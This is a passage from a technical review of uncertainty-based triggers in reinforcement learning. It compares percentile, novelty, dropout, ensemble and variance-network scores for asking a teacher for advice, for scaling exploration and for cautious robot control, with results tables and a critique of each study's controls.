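When the scores change over time, this rate changes too. If each new score is lower than all the earlier ones, it is always at the bottom of the list and the student never asks. If each is higher than all the earlier ones, the student always asks. For the cases in between, suppose that scores vary randomly around a trend that moves steadily in one direction, and that the variation follows a normal distribution. The share of steps on which the student asks then depends on how far the trend moves while the buffer fills, measured in standard deviations of the variation:

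| Movement of the trend over one buffer | Share of steps with a request, falling scores | Share of steps with a request, rising scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 5% | 65% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1% | 78% |

A student whose scores fall as it learns therefore asks less often, as it should. But once the scores level off, it goes back to asking 30% of the time, however low the scores are. Even an ideal score would not prevent this. Suppose the score is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, and the student has visited every state between 10,000 and 20,000 times. All the scores lie between 0.007 and 0.010, yet the student still asks in the least visited states, even though it knows nearly everything about them.

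As with the 2021 threshold, multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change when the student asks. With rewards ten times as large, the threshold in the example would be 11 and the current score 13, and the student would still ask. Sahir and colleagues could therefore use the same settings for every game, whereas RCMP needed a threshold chosen for each task. However, the scale can also drift during training, because dropout's spread tends to grow with the Q-values as the student improves. The buffer then holds scores from when the Q-values were lower, so winning more points makes the student ask more often.

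Like the adaptive threshold of Pîslar and colleagues, the percentile therefore solves the problem of units but only ranks a state against recent ones. Because only the ranking matters, a fixed dropout rate is less harmful here than in Thompson sampling. The spread does not have to shrink, as long as it is larger in less familiar states.

Sahir and colleagues chose the 70th percentile after also considering the 80th and 90th. They suggest a schedule that starts near the 50th percentile and later approaches the 100th. If the scores stayed stable, this schedule alone would gradually lower the student's request rate from one half to almost zero.

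### Five Atari games

The experiment covered *Enduro*, *Freeway*, *Pong*, *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*, with 5 million training steps and ten runs for each student. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers paused training and let the student play ten test games. This table shows the average test score over the whole of training, so it rewards fast learning as well as a good final result:

| Student | *Enduro* | *Freeway* | *Pong* | *Q\*bert* | *Seaquest* |
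|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 770 | 20.4 | −7.1 | 1,463 | 2,382 |
| Early advising | 819 | 21.9 | −3.6 | 780 | 3,740 |
| Random advising | 833 | 19.5 | −4.2 | 1,232 | 2,762 |
| Asks when uncertain, no reuse | 820 | 21.4 | −4.1 | 874 | 3,739 |
| 2021 method (one threshold, with reuse) | 832 | 23.4 | 1.7 | 1,163 | 4,006 |
| Asks when uncertain, with reuse (two thresholds) | 822 | 23.5 | 2.1 | 1,200 | 4,047 |

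Without reuse, the student that asked when uncertain scored about the same as the student that asked early. They were one point apart in *Enduro* and *Seaquest*. The early student was slightly ahead in *Freeway* and *Pong*, and the uncertain student was ahead in *Q\*bert*, but none of these gaps was large compared with the standard errors. The start-up rule probably contributed to the similar scores, because both students ask at every step until they have used 41% of the budget. The uncertainty score can change only the timing of the other 59%.

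Even that part may not have lasted long. If scores stayed stable, a student asking on 30% of steps would use up the remaining 14,800 requests in about 49,000 steps, exhausting its budget after little more than 1% of training. Falling scores would make the budget last longer. The students that used their own uncertainty did spread their requests more widely, though erratically, than the 2021 method, which used most of its budget early.

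Reuse made a clearer difference. Both students with reuse were significantly ahead of the others during the early and middle part of training in *Freeway*, for most of training in *Pong* and towards the end in *Q\*bert*. The differences between these two students were not statistically significant. Sahir and colleagues had expected the student with two thresholds to do better and wrote that the result surprised them.

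To find out why, they measured how often each imitation network agreed with the teacher in the states that the student visited. In three runs of *Pong*, the two networks were about equally accurate, so asking at different times had produced advice that was about equally useful for imitation, at least in that game. As in 2021, the comparison did not include a student that asked at random and reused the answers. The results therefore don't rule out that almost any way of collecting 25,000 pieces of advice would be good enough once the student reuses them.

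In *Q\*bert*, every advised student had a lower overall score than the student without advice, but the two with reuse had higher scores by the end. In the middle third of training, the student without advice averaged 1,709, while the two with reuse averaged 610 and 660. They overtook it only in the last third and finished at 3,508 and 3,654, against 2,679 without advice. By then they played nearly as well as the teacher, which averaged 3,705.

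### The same percentile applied to unfamiliar states

In 2023, Wei and colleagues used the same percentile with a score that involves neither dropout nor Q-values. They distrusted the student's own uncertainty, so they had the student ask for advice when a state looks unlike those it has met. This requires a network that turns each screen into a list of numbers, called its features.

The student trains this network on its own transitions. One copy of the network uses the current state and the action taken to predict the features that a second copy produces for the next state. The second copy is updated slowly toward the first, which keeps the prediction target steady. The student retrains the network every 10,000 steps until its advice budget runs out. The features adapt to the student because its actions determine which transitions the network is trained on, but its Q-values are not used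 in the score.

The student compares the features of the current state with those of all earlier states and averages the results. This average equals a single comparison with the average feature vector, so the student does not need to store the earlier features. It keeps the last 200 averages in a queue and asks the teacher when the current average is above the queue's 70th percentile. Until the queue is full, it asks at every step. This start-up phase uses 200 requests, compared with about 10,200 for Sahir's student.

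Wei and colleagues call the result of the comparison a distance, but the printed formula multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. For lists of unit length, this gives a similarity, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and lower when they differ. If the code followed the formula literally, the student would ask in the most typical states. The paper's explanation makes clear that it should ask in the least typical ones, so the code may well subtract the similarity from 1. With stable scores, the student would make just as many requests in either case because the threshold is a percentile, so a designer cannot detect a reversed score from the request rate.

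Averaging over all earlier states can also mislead the student. If half of them have the features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). A state from either group has a similarity of 0.5 to this average, but a state with features (0.71, 0.71), which the student has never seen, has a similarity of 0.71 and so counts as more familiar. Comparing the current state with its nearest neighbours would avoid this, but the student would have to store many more features.

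The short queue makes the threshold react quickly. At four frames per decision and 60 frames per second, 200 decisions cover about 13 seconds of play, while the 10,000 scores in the buffer of Sahir's student cover about 11 minutes. The shorter window leaves less time for the scale of the scores to drift. But it also means the student compares each screen only with the last few seconds of play, so it asks about screens that are unusual for that stretch, even if the whole stretch is familiar.

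Wei and colleagues reran Sahir's two-threshold student alongside their own, with five runs per game. This table gives the area under the learning curve, on a scale where higher is better:

| Game | No advice | Early advising | Sahir's two thresholds | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| *Q\*bert* | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
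| *Pong* | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| *Enduro* | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The new student performed best in all six games, by a wide margin in *Freeway*, *Q\*bert* and *Enduro*. The rerun also reproduced the odd result in *Q\*bert*, where Sahir's student learned more slowly than one without advice.

The experiment does not show how much of the lead came from asking at better moments, because the new student also received a bonus reward for following reused advice. The researchers set the bonus separately for different games, starting at 0.1 for *Pong*, 0.2 for *Enduro* and 0.5 for the other four. The student learned more slowly when they replaced the feature-based trigger with early advising, but they changed the bonus to a fixed value at the same time.

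Another test varied the advice budget in *Freeway* and *Q\*bert*. Raising it from 5,000 to 25,000 requests helped the new student considerably but Sahir's student very little. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the states in which Sahir's student asks for advice. Their explanation fits a score that changes little from one screen to the next. When a run of similar screens scores above the threshold, the student asks about all of them and gets nearly the same advice each time.

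### Limits on the length and frequency of advice

Advice over several consecutive steps can also be useful, because a single action rarely shows an agent how to complete a manoeuvre. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* tests this with a simulated car crossing intersections that have no traffic lights or signs. The agent controls only acceleration and braking. The expert is a rule-based driver that knows the position of every vehicle, while the agent relies on a camera and a laser scanner.

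The agent keeps separate buffers for two uncertainty scores. The epistemic score measures the disagreement between several output heads, and the aleatoric score measures how widely the worse outcomes of the agent's intended action vary. The agent asks the expert when either score exceeds a percentile of that score's buffer. The paper rejects fixed thresholds for much the same reasons as Pîslar and colleagues, and adds that a threshold set too low would make the agent depend on the expert.

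Using two scores instead of one raises the request rate. With stable scores and the 90th percentile as the threshold for both, the agent would ask on 10% to 20% of steps, depending on how often both scores are high at once, and on 19% if the scores were independent. Aleatoric uncertainty does not disappear with learning, so the agent is meant to keep asking at a blind corner however often it has been there.

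When the trigger fires, the agent follows the expert for a fixed number of steps and then may not ask again for another fixed number. With five steps of each, advice can cover at most about half of all steps, even while the scores are rising and a percentile rule alone would fire nearly every time. This table shows the share of successful crossings in traffic at 75% of the simulator's capacity, and at full capacity:

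| Agent | 75% traffic | Full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| One step of advice, one step without | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Five steps of advice, five without | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Ten steps of advice, ten without | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Ten steps of advice, twenty without | 0.66 | 0.53 |

One-step advice was no better than none, but five-step advice raised the success rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. The agent could receive advice during half of its training. When this was extended to three quarters, success in the lighter traffic fell to 0.64, lower than without advice. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.03 and 0.09 over three training runs, so the smaller differences mean little. No agent received five-step advice at random or at the start of training, so the gain may come from the length of the advice and not from the uncertainty that triggered it.

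### Scaling exploration instead of switching it on

With any threshold, an agent can respond in opposite ways to two states with almost the same score. If the threshold is 0.110, it asks for advice at 0.111 but not at 0.109. This is hard to avoid when the response is all or nothing, though the agent can make the probability of asking depend on the score, as the advice-novelty student does. When the response is exploration, the agent can explore more where it is less certain.

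Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, build an agent on this idea, which they presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. The agent draws each action from a probability distribution:

action ~ D( policy's action, g(f(s)) )

The distribution D is centred on the action that the policy recommends. f(s) is any uncertainty score, and g keeps the score within a sensible range and sets the width of the distribution. The agent does almost exactly what its policy recommends when the score is low, and tries actions further away when it is high. The experiments did not include a dropout score, but one could replace f(s).

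The motivation is that epsilon-greedy exploration works poorly on long sequences of actions. Suppose an agent has learned the first 100 steps of a path across a frozen lake, where a wrong step means falling through a hole. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, it leaves the path with a probability of 7.5% per step, so it reaches the end of the known part, where exploration would be useful, in only about one episode in 2,400.

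The first test used a lake of 1,500 by 1,500 tiles, with rewards that grow along the correct path. The new agent scored states by visit counts. Over 30,000 training episodes and five runs, its average test reward was 88,854, compared with 334 for epsilon-greedy. An agent that added a bonus based on the same visit counts to its reward averaged only 393, because it kept exploring the start of the path. An ensemble agent that preferred actions with uncertain values also found the whole path, but it needed 16,800 episodes, compared with 4,515 for the new agent.

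Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also prove that their agent explores efficiently in problems of this type, where exactly one action in each state leads to a better state. They assume that the uncertainty score falls towards zero once the agent has found the right action. Visit-based scores do this, but dropout with a fixed rate does not, so the guarantee would not apply to it.

They then used six simulated robots, including a walker, an ant and a humanoid. The baseline was TD3, an actor-critic method that explores by adding random noise of constant size to its actions. They replaced the constant with a noise level that depends on a score, either the novelty score from random network distillation or the disagreement between value networks. The table shows the average test reward over training, from 15 runs:

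| Robot | Constant noise | Noise scaled by novelty | Noise scaled by disagreement | Novelty as a reward bonus | Preference for uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 564 | 745 | 413 | 1 | 355 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 293 | 10 | 245 |
| Swimmer | 40 | 52 | 36 | −3 | 32 |
| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | 1,134 | −2,658 | 585 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 512 | 85 | 89 |
| Humanoid standing up | 61,511 | 73,895 | 72,978 | 55,211 | 54,928 |

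Scaling the noise by novelty beat constant noise on every robot. Scaling it by disagreement did better on the three harder robots and worse on the other three. In each case, the agent did better when it used a score to scale its noise than when it used the same kind of score as a bonus or a preference.

Some of the new agents' advantage may come simply from less noise. Their noise level is g = 0.2 × sigmoid(f), and f is never negative, so the level stays between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0 gives 0.10, a score of 1 gives 0.15 and a score of 4 gives 0.20. The baseline always used 0.2, so the new agents were never noisier than it and usually less noisy. A baseline with constant noise of 0.1 or 0.15 would have tested this explanation. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis considered a function that removes the noise completely when the score is 0, but decided against it because the agent would then collect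 nearly identical experience and might forget what it had learned elsewhere.

On the DeepSea grid, where an agent must move right at every step, one version of the framework solved grids of about 80 rows, while its best competitors, including bootstrapped DQN, struggled beyond 60. But this version imitates an older method that occasionally repeats one action for a random number of steps. Its "uncertainty" is a small fixed probability of starting such a run, then 1 until the run ends, so it does not depend on what the agent knows about the state. The result supports repeating an action on a task that requires it, but provides no evidence about uncertainty scores.

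For tasks with unsafe states, they divide the uncertainty score by the expected cost of being in a state, so the agent explores little where that cost is high. On a version of the frozen lake with forbidden tiles, this agent never entered one during testing and averaged a reward of 19,255. Without the cost term, the agent averaged a reward of 59,865 and entered 0.01 forbidden tiles per episode, compared with 0.34 for epsilon-greedy. Both versions of the agent started with a safe policy for the states next to the forbidden tiles, which makes the comparison with epsilon-greedy less informative.

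Even without a threshold, the method depends on the scale of its scores. The sigmoid responds only to scores between about 0 and 4, so much larger scores give the maximum noise and much smaller ones give the minimum. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis multiplied the outputs of the novelty networks by 187.5, which multiplies the squared error by about 35,000. They chose that number by watching how the agent behaved, and set the weight of the disagreement score by trial on the hopper. They then used both settings for every robot, although the disagreement score still grows with the size of the rewards. An agent could avoid this by replacing each score with its rank among recent scores before computing the noise. But, as with the percentile rule, it would then keep exploring at the same average rate long after it had stopped learning anything new.

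## 2022: dropout, ensembles and learned variance compared as triggers

The earlier triggers used different scores, rules for asking and tasks, so their results did not show which score works best. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, tested three scores with the same rule, taken from RCMP, using a fixed threshold and a limited advice budget.

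The student was a DQN with two hidden layers of 256 units. For the dropout score, Nuttall trained a second network beside the student, much as Sahir and colleagues did. This network had dropout on the final layer and ran ten passes per state. The ensemble had two to five complete networks, and the student acted on their average. The third score came from a variance network, which had not been used to trigger advice before.

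### A network that learns its own variance

A variance network outputs two numbers for each action, a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises

loss = (y − μ)² + λ · [ (y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ² ]

where y is the usual DQN target and λ sets the weight of the second part. Nuttall took this weighting from Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, who wanted to stop noisy value estimates from slowing an agent's learning. For a fixed μ, the bracket is smallest when σ² equals the average of (y − μ)², so the network learns the typical squared gap between its prediction and its target. If the targets for some action are 9 and 11 equally often and the network predicts 10, the best σ² is 1.

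Nuttall describes this as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which would make it a poor reason to ask for advice. But the gap also includes the network's own mistakes. If the network in the example still predicted 6, the squared gaps would be 9 and 25, and the best σ² would be 17. In three of Nuttall's four tasks, chance affects little beyond the starting position, so the learned variance probably came mostly from prediction errors and from targets that moved as the student improved. Both of these sources shrink with successful learning. The score is weak in states unlike any in the replay buffer, where σ² is as arbitrary as the Q-value.

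### CartPole

The tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. The teacher was a trained DQN with the same design as the student, which could request advice up to 2,000 times. For each task, Nuttall tried four settings of each method (the dropout rate, the number of networks or λ) with each of six thresholds, and ran every combination 15 times. All three methods then used the same threshold in a given task. Every ten episodes, the student played ten test games without learning.

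In CartPole, the agent earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The total in this table adds up the test scores along the learning curve:

| Student | Total score | Score at episode 30 | Requests by episode 30 | Requests by episode 50 | Requests by episode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 1,166 | 49 | – | – | – |
| Dropout | 1,212 | 30 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
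| Ensemble | 1,254 | 51 | 1 | 862 | 1,653 |
| Variance network | 1,463 | 165 | 262 | 312 | 409 |

The variance network clearly performed best, with about a fifth as many requests as dropout. Dropout's total was only 46 points higher than plain DQN's, with standard errors of 19 and 27.

The dropout student used its whole budget within 25 episodes because its uncertainty score rose as it learned. After episode 15, the score never fell below the threshold of 0.3. Dropout's variance grows with the square of the output, and Q-values in CartPole start near 0 and can reach about 127 for a student that never drops the pole. Nuttall chose a dropout rate of 0.8. If the 256 units contribute equally, the variance is Q²/64, which passes 0.3 at a Q-value of 4.4. The student would therefore count as uncertain once its Q-value corresponded to keeping the pole up for about five more steps. At a Q-value of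 100, its score would be 156. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the score would pass the threshold at a Q-value of about 26, so the same problem would occur later in training.

Using all of the teacher's advice at the start helped little. At episode 30, the dropout student was behind plain DQN, perhaps because the teacher, which was perfect, had filled the student's replay buffer with games in which the pole never fell.

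The ensemble, by contrast, led to too few requests early in training. Newly initialised networks all output values near zero, so they agree most before they have learned anything. The ensemble's score stayed below 0.3 until about episode 30, by which time the student had made roughly one request. The shared threshold was too low for dropout's score and, early in training, too high for the ensemble's. Nuttall also varied the budget and found that the variance network did best with a small one, while dropout seemed best with a very large one. The dropout result fits a student that makes requests at nearly every step.

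Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested uncertainty scores for DQNs on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, without any advice. During training, the epistemic scores of dropout and of an ensemble rose or failed to settle. Of the four methods tested, only PostNet had a score that fell. PostNet estimates how densely the agent's experience covers the region around a state, much like a smoothed visit count. In a second test, they replaced the state with random noise and checked whether the scores were higher than in ordinary play. Dropout and the ensemble also did poorly on this test, although it is about the easiest one for an out-of-distribution score.

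### Acrobot, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander

The differences between the scores were less consistent in the other three tasks. This table gives total scores with standard errors, with a fixed threshold:

| Task | Plain DQN | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −15,176 ± 341 | −13,959 ± 257 | −12,857 ± 389 | −11,154 ± 240 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 ± 125 | −11,506 ± 134 | −10,818 ± 117 | −10,906 ± 108 |
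| Lunar Lander | 1,135 ± 341 | 1,858 ± 517 | 1,992 ± 801 | 1,967 ± 950 |

In Acrobot, the variance network was significantly better than the ensemble, though every advised student had used its whole budget by episode 150. By episode 600, all students, including the one without advice, played about equally well, so advice only sped up learning.

Mountain Car gives the agent −1 per step until the car reaches the top of the hill, so a student that never gets there scores −200 in every game. Plain DQN was still at −200 after 600 episodes, while the three advised students finished between −155 and −167. The ensemble and the variance network did not differ significantly, and dropout began to solve the task more than 100 episodes after them. By episode 150, when all three students were still scoring −200, the ensemble had made 174 requests for advice, dropout 780 and the variance network all 2,000.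 The early requests evidently helped, because the variance network had the best score at episode 300.

Dropout ranked last of the three scores in every task, but its ranking in Lunar Lander is uninformative because it trailed the ensemble by only 134 points and both standard errors were above 500.

### A threshold that follows the student's reward

To avoid choosing a threshold for each task, Nuttall proposed the reward-adaptive query threshold. Like Sahir's percentile rule, it compares the current score with recent ones:

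share = (number of stored scores below the current one) / (number of stored scores)

The student asks if the share is greater than q. Sahir and colleagues in effect kept q at 0.7. Here q starts at 0.75 and moves with the student's results:

- if the latest episode's reward is at least the average of the last N episodes, q rises by 0.05;
- if it is lower, q falls by 0.05.

The limits are 0.5 and 0.999. Suppose that seven of ten stored scores are below the current one, so that the share is 0.7. With q at 0.75, the student does not ask. If its recent rewards were 90, 110, 120 and 140, the latest is above the average of 115 and q rises to 0.80. After a run of bad episodes, q might be 0.65, and the student would ask in the same state. (The printed algorithm resets q to 0.75 at every call, but Nuttall's plot shows it climbing during training, so the code presumably carries it over.)

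When scores are stable, a student asks on a share 1 − q of its steps. A student that keeps improving therefore goes from asking on a quarter of its steps to almost never asking, which the fixed percentile would not allow. This also counteracts the growth in dropout's scores on CartPole, where scores and rewards rise together.

However, the rule responds to improvement rather than skill. Once a student's rewards vary around a steady level, about half its episodes will score above average, so q wanders between its limits however well the student plays. The problem is worse when a Mountain Car student scores −200 every time, because each score matches its average, so q rises after each failure and reaches its maximum after five. The students in Nuttall's experiment still used most of their budget on that task, probably because scores that keep rising exceed nearly all the stored ones.

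Nuttall reports that the rule cut dropout's requests on CartPole by 33%. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis's count of requests, in which the dropout student with the adaptive threshold had used all 2,000 by the time it reached its final performance. The variance network needed 536 and the ensemble 1,105.

This table shows how the total scores changed when the adaptive threshold replaced the fixed one:

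| Task | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +26 | +59 | −78 |
| Acrobot | −455 | +950 | −209 |
| Mountain Car | +168 | +22 | +186 |
| Lunar Lander | −301 | −1,058 | +1,260 |

Only two of the twelve changes are more than twice their standard error: the ensemble's gain in Acrobot and the variance network's loss in CartPole. The adaptive rule thus did about as well as a threshold tuned for each task.

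The adaptive results suggest that scale only partly explains why the three scores led to such different requests. Scale matters for a fixed threshold, since 0.3 does not mean the same thing for dropout as for an ensemble. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), which tested seven scores on robot perception data with no reinforcement learning, supports this explanation. When the scores were on a common scale, the entropy from dropout passes led to the same decision to act or defer as the entropy from a single pass in about 98% of cases. The adaptive threshold also removes differences of scale, because it ranks each score among recent ones. Yet dropout was still well behind in Acrobot with this threshold, at −14,414 against −11,907 for the ensemble and −11,363 for the variance network. Something other than scale must have separated the methods there, either the order in which they rank states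 or the differences between the students themselves.

### Calibration of Q-value uncertainty

Nuttall also asked whether the scores were accurate as statements about error. An estimate is calibrated if the true value falls below the predicted 10% point 10% of the time, below the 50% point half of the time, and so on. The calibration error adds up the squared gaps between the stated and observed shares:

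calibration error = Σ (stated share − observed share)²

The first test was a simple regression, with 2,000 points scattered around a straight line. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the left, 1 in the middle and 3 on the right. The variance network had a calibration error of 0.003, compared with 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble.

This test was bound to favour the variance network. Dropout and the ensemble estimate how far the predicted line may be from the true one, and with 2,000 points there is little uncertainty about that. The right-hand side has about 625 points, enough to estimate the line with a standard error of about 0.12. A perfect 90% interval for the line would extend about 0.2 either way and contain only 5% of the points, because they scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3. Gal's formula for dropout adds observation noise as a separate term,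 which this comparison left out.

For Q-values, Nuttall had each student play 100 games from the starting state, recorded the discounted rewards, and compared them with the student's predicted distribution for one action in that state. None of the methods was well calibrated after training, and most understated the true uncertainty. The variance network understated it in every task except CartPole, even though its average score was higher than those of the other two methods.

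Several causes could produce this result. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) states that uncertainty about a value is harder to estimate than one-step error because it depends on everything that may happen later. It adds that researchers understand ensembles trained on value targets less well than ordinary ones. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a simple ensemble of Q-networks has too little diversity, so it understates its uncertainty. A wrong mean has the same effect on the test as a narrow spread, and Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its targets use the highest of several noisy estimates.

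Uncertainty estimates could be useful even when poorly calibrated. In Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.11 and the variance network's was 5.66, yet their total scores were almost equal with a fixed threshold. Nuttall concludes that calibration may matter less for advice, probably because a trigger depends mainly on the order of the uncertainty estimates, which the calibration test does not check. The test also covered only one state at the end of training, whereas the student had used its advice budget much earlier and across many states.

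### Tuned settings and missing controls

The three students differed in more than how they measured uncertainty. The ensemble student acted on the average of several networks, which can improve play even without advice. The variance network's loss gives less weight to noisy targets, so it changed how the student learned as well as when it asked for advice. Nuttall did not test an ensemble or a variance network without advice, so the variance network's lead in CartPole and Acrobot may be partly due to its loss.

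Unlike Da Silva and colleagues, Nuttall did not compare the triggers with random or importance advising. Nuttall did not test early advising either. A later experiment shows why such comparisons matter. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026), an agent in a small grid world could consult a language model, and rival agents had the same number of requests. The selective rule beat random requests in one of four comparisons and never did significantly better than making the same number of requests early. With a rule based only on epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold in nearly every state, and the agent did worse than one that never asked.

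In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to check, when tuning, whether the best settings lie at the edge of the range they tried. In CartPole, dropout's rate of 0.8 was the highest that Nuttall tried, and the threshold of 0.3 was the lowest. A higher threshold might have suited dropout better, but all three methods shared the same threshold.

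The same group measured how often tuning for each task leads to a wrong ranking, using four other algorithms on tasks that included all of Nuttall's. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, ran every setting 250 times to establish the correct order, then simulated 10,000 smaller studies:

| Task | Wrong ranking with 10 runs | Wrong ranking with 30 runs |
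|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0% | 0% |
| Acrobot | 31% | 22% |
| Mountain Car | 9% | 7% |
| Lunar Lander | 7% | 1% |

Nuttall's 15 runs fall between the two columns. The rates depend on how far apart the algorithms are, so they do not apply directly to the three scores, but they suggest more confidence in the CartPole result than in the Acrobot result.

Measuring progress in episodes also affects the comparison. Patterson and colleagues warn in the 2023 guide that a fixed number of episodes can give some agents much more experience than others. In CartPole, an episode lasts as long as the pole stays up, and the student trains at every step, so a student that scores 165 gets more than five times as much training per episode as one that scores 30. Advice from a perfect teacher also lengthens the early episodes. Counting episodes makes sense if each one ends in a damaging failure, as Charpentier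 and colleagues note for CartPole and Lunar Lander, but it exaggerates how much better a student learns from the same amount of data.

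## 2017–2026: trained agents that ask for help or play safe when uncertain

A student that asks for help needlessly wastes a little of its advice budget, but for a robot, or any agent that has finished training and now has to perform, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1%. Dropout's variance is not a probability, so designers have either included it in a cost function or chosen a threshold by trial.

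### Slowing down when the network is unsure

A robot has to collide to learn what leads to a collision. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) wanted to keep these training collisions at low speed for a drone and a radio-controlled car. Each robot had a network that took a small greyscale camera image and a planned sequence of movements as input. The logistic function, L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converted the network's output f into a collision probability.

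The researchers trained several copies of the network on resampled data, as in the bootstrap, and used dropout in each copy. They combined the two methods because a robot can run only a few copies in real time, which gives a rough estimate, and because dropout alone understates uncertainty. The robot then used a deliberately pessimistic probability:

collision probability = L( mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f )

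The expected cost of a collision was this probability times the square of the speed, times a constant. If f has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the probability is 12% with λ = 0 and 38% with λ = 1. To keep the expected cost the same, a robot with λ = 1 would have to drive at 56% of the speed of a robot with λ = 0. The robot moves more slowly where its networks' predictions differ, so the method needs no threshold or backup controller.

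Kahn and colleagues measured the spread of f because large differences in f become small differences in probability near 0 and 1, which can hide disagreement. The score of the 2021 imitation network has this problem.

In simulation, a drone using 50 networks and a dropout rate of 0.2 had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With λ = 0, it approached that speed but had fast crashes during training. Positive values of λ made the crashes slower, although a high λ also slowed learning.

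The researchers then ran a control that most advice experiments lack, replacing the standard deviation with a constant so that the robot was equally cautious everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make it safer, and a constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task. A larger penalty for collisions, without the uncertainty term, did not reduce crashes either. The benefit therefore came from being more cautious where uncertainty was higher.

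The evidence from real robots is more limited. Kahn and colleagues had time for only five networks, with a dropout rate of 0.05. The real drone crashed much less often with λ = 2, but it approached its target speed more slowly and performed worse in the end. In only two runs, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second at a similar overall speed. They warn that overly pessimistic estimates would leave a robot "perpetually scared". They did not test dropout and the bootstrap separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

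### Steering away from uncertain pedestrians

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, applied the idea to moving obstacles. Their simulated vehicle chose among 11 headings. Five networks with a memory of earlier observations predicted the chance of a collision for each heading, and each network ran 20 times with a dropout rate of 0.3. The 100 passes took 32 milliseconds on a modest processor. The vehicle took the heading with the lowest value of

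200 · variance + 25 · mean collision probability + 2 · time to the goal

Their vehicle keeps its distance from uncertain areas. They did not tie the uncertainty penalty to speed, as Kahn's team did, because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway.

The weight started at −50,000 and was 200 only at the end of training, so the vehicle first sought out uncertain actions and later avoided them. With a constant weight and an obstacle close in front of the vehicle, training got stuck on a policy that collided in 80% of runs.

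After training, the researchers altered the vehicle's observations in four ways and compared it with a vehicle that ignored the variance:

| Observations | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the vehicle that ignored variance |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
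| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The score rose in all four altered conditions. Its maximum is about 2.75, because it sums the variances of 11 probabilities and each variance cannot exceed about 0.25. A score of 2.41 is possible only if the passes were split almost evenly between predicting a near-certain collision and near-certain safety. A higher score did not always come with a larger benefit, since the condition with missing observations had the second-highest score but no reduction in collisions.

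Lütjens and colleagues also tested the vehicle among pedestrians who did not make way for it, after training it among pedestrians who did. Its uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may be overconfident, or that the new pedestrians resembled the cooperative ones, who also walk in straight lines when far away. If the second explanation is right, a better estimator might not help much, because the positions and velocities were familiar and only the pedestrians' reactions had changed.

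### Do the scores detect unfamiliar states?

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty could be used to detect unfamiliar situations, without having the agent respond to them differently. Their agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half. At intervals during training, they measured its uncertainty in this grid and in a mirrored version, where it started on the right and had to go left. The agent never trained on the mirrored version, so its uncertainty should have been higher there.

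With ten bootstrapped heads, the uncertainty score stayed higher in the unfamiliar, mirrored grid than in the familiar one throughout the 10,000 training episodes, and randomized priors widened the gap. The score in the familiar grid also fell as the agent learned. Two dropout networks, one with a fixed dropout rate of 0.05 and one that learned its rate, showed neither pattern reliably. Their scores sometimes rose during training. The mirrored grid had the higher score in some early episodes, but the order later reversed, so a trigger would then have asked for help more readily in the familiar grid.

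Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected the learned dropout rate to help, since it removes the assumption behind Lemma 1. It did not, possibly because an agent that expects little reward in an unfamiliar state can have a small spread in its estimates there, whatever its dropout rate.

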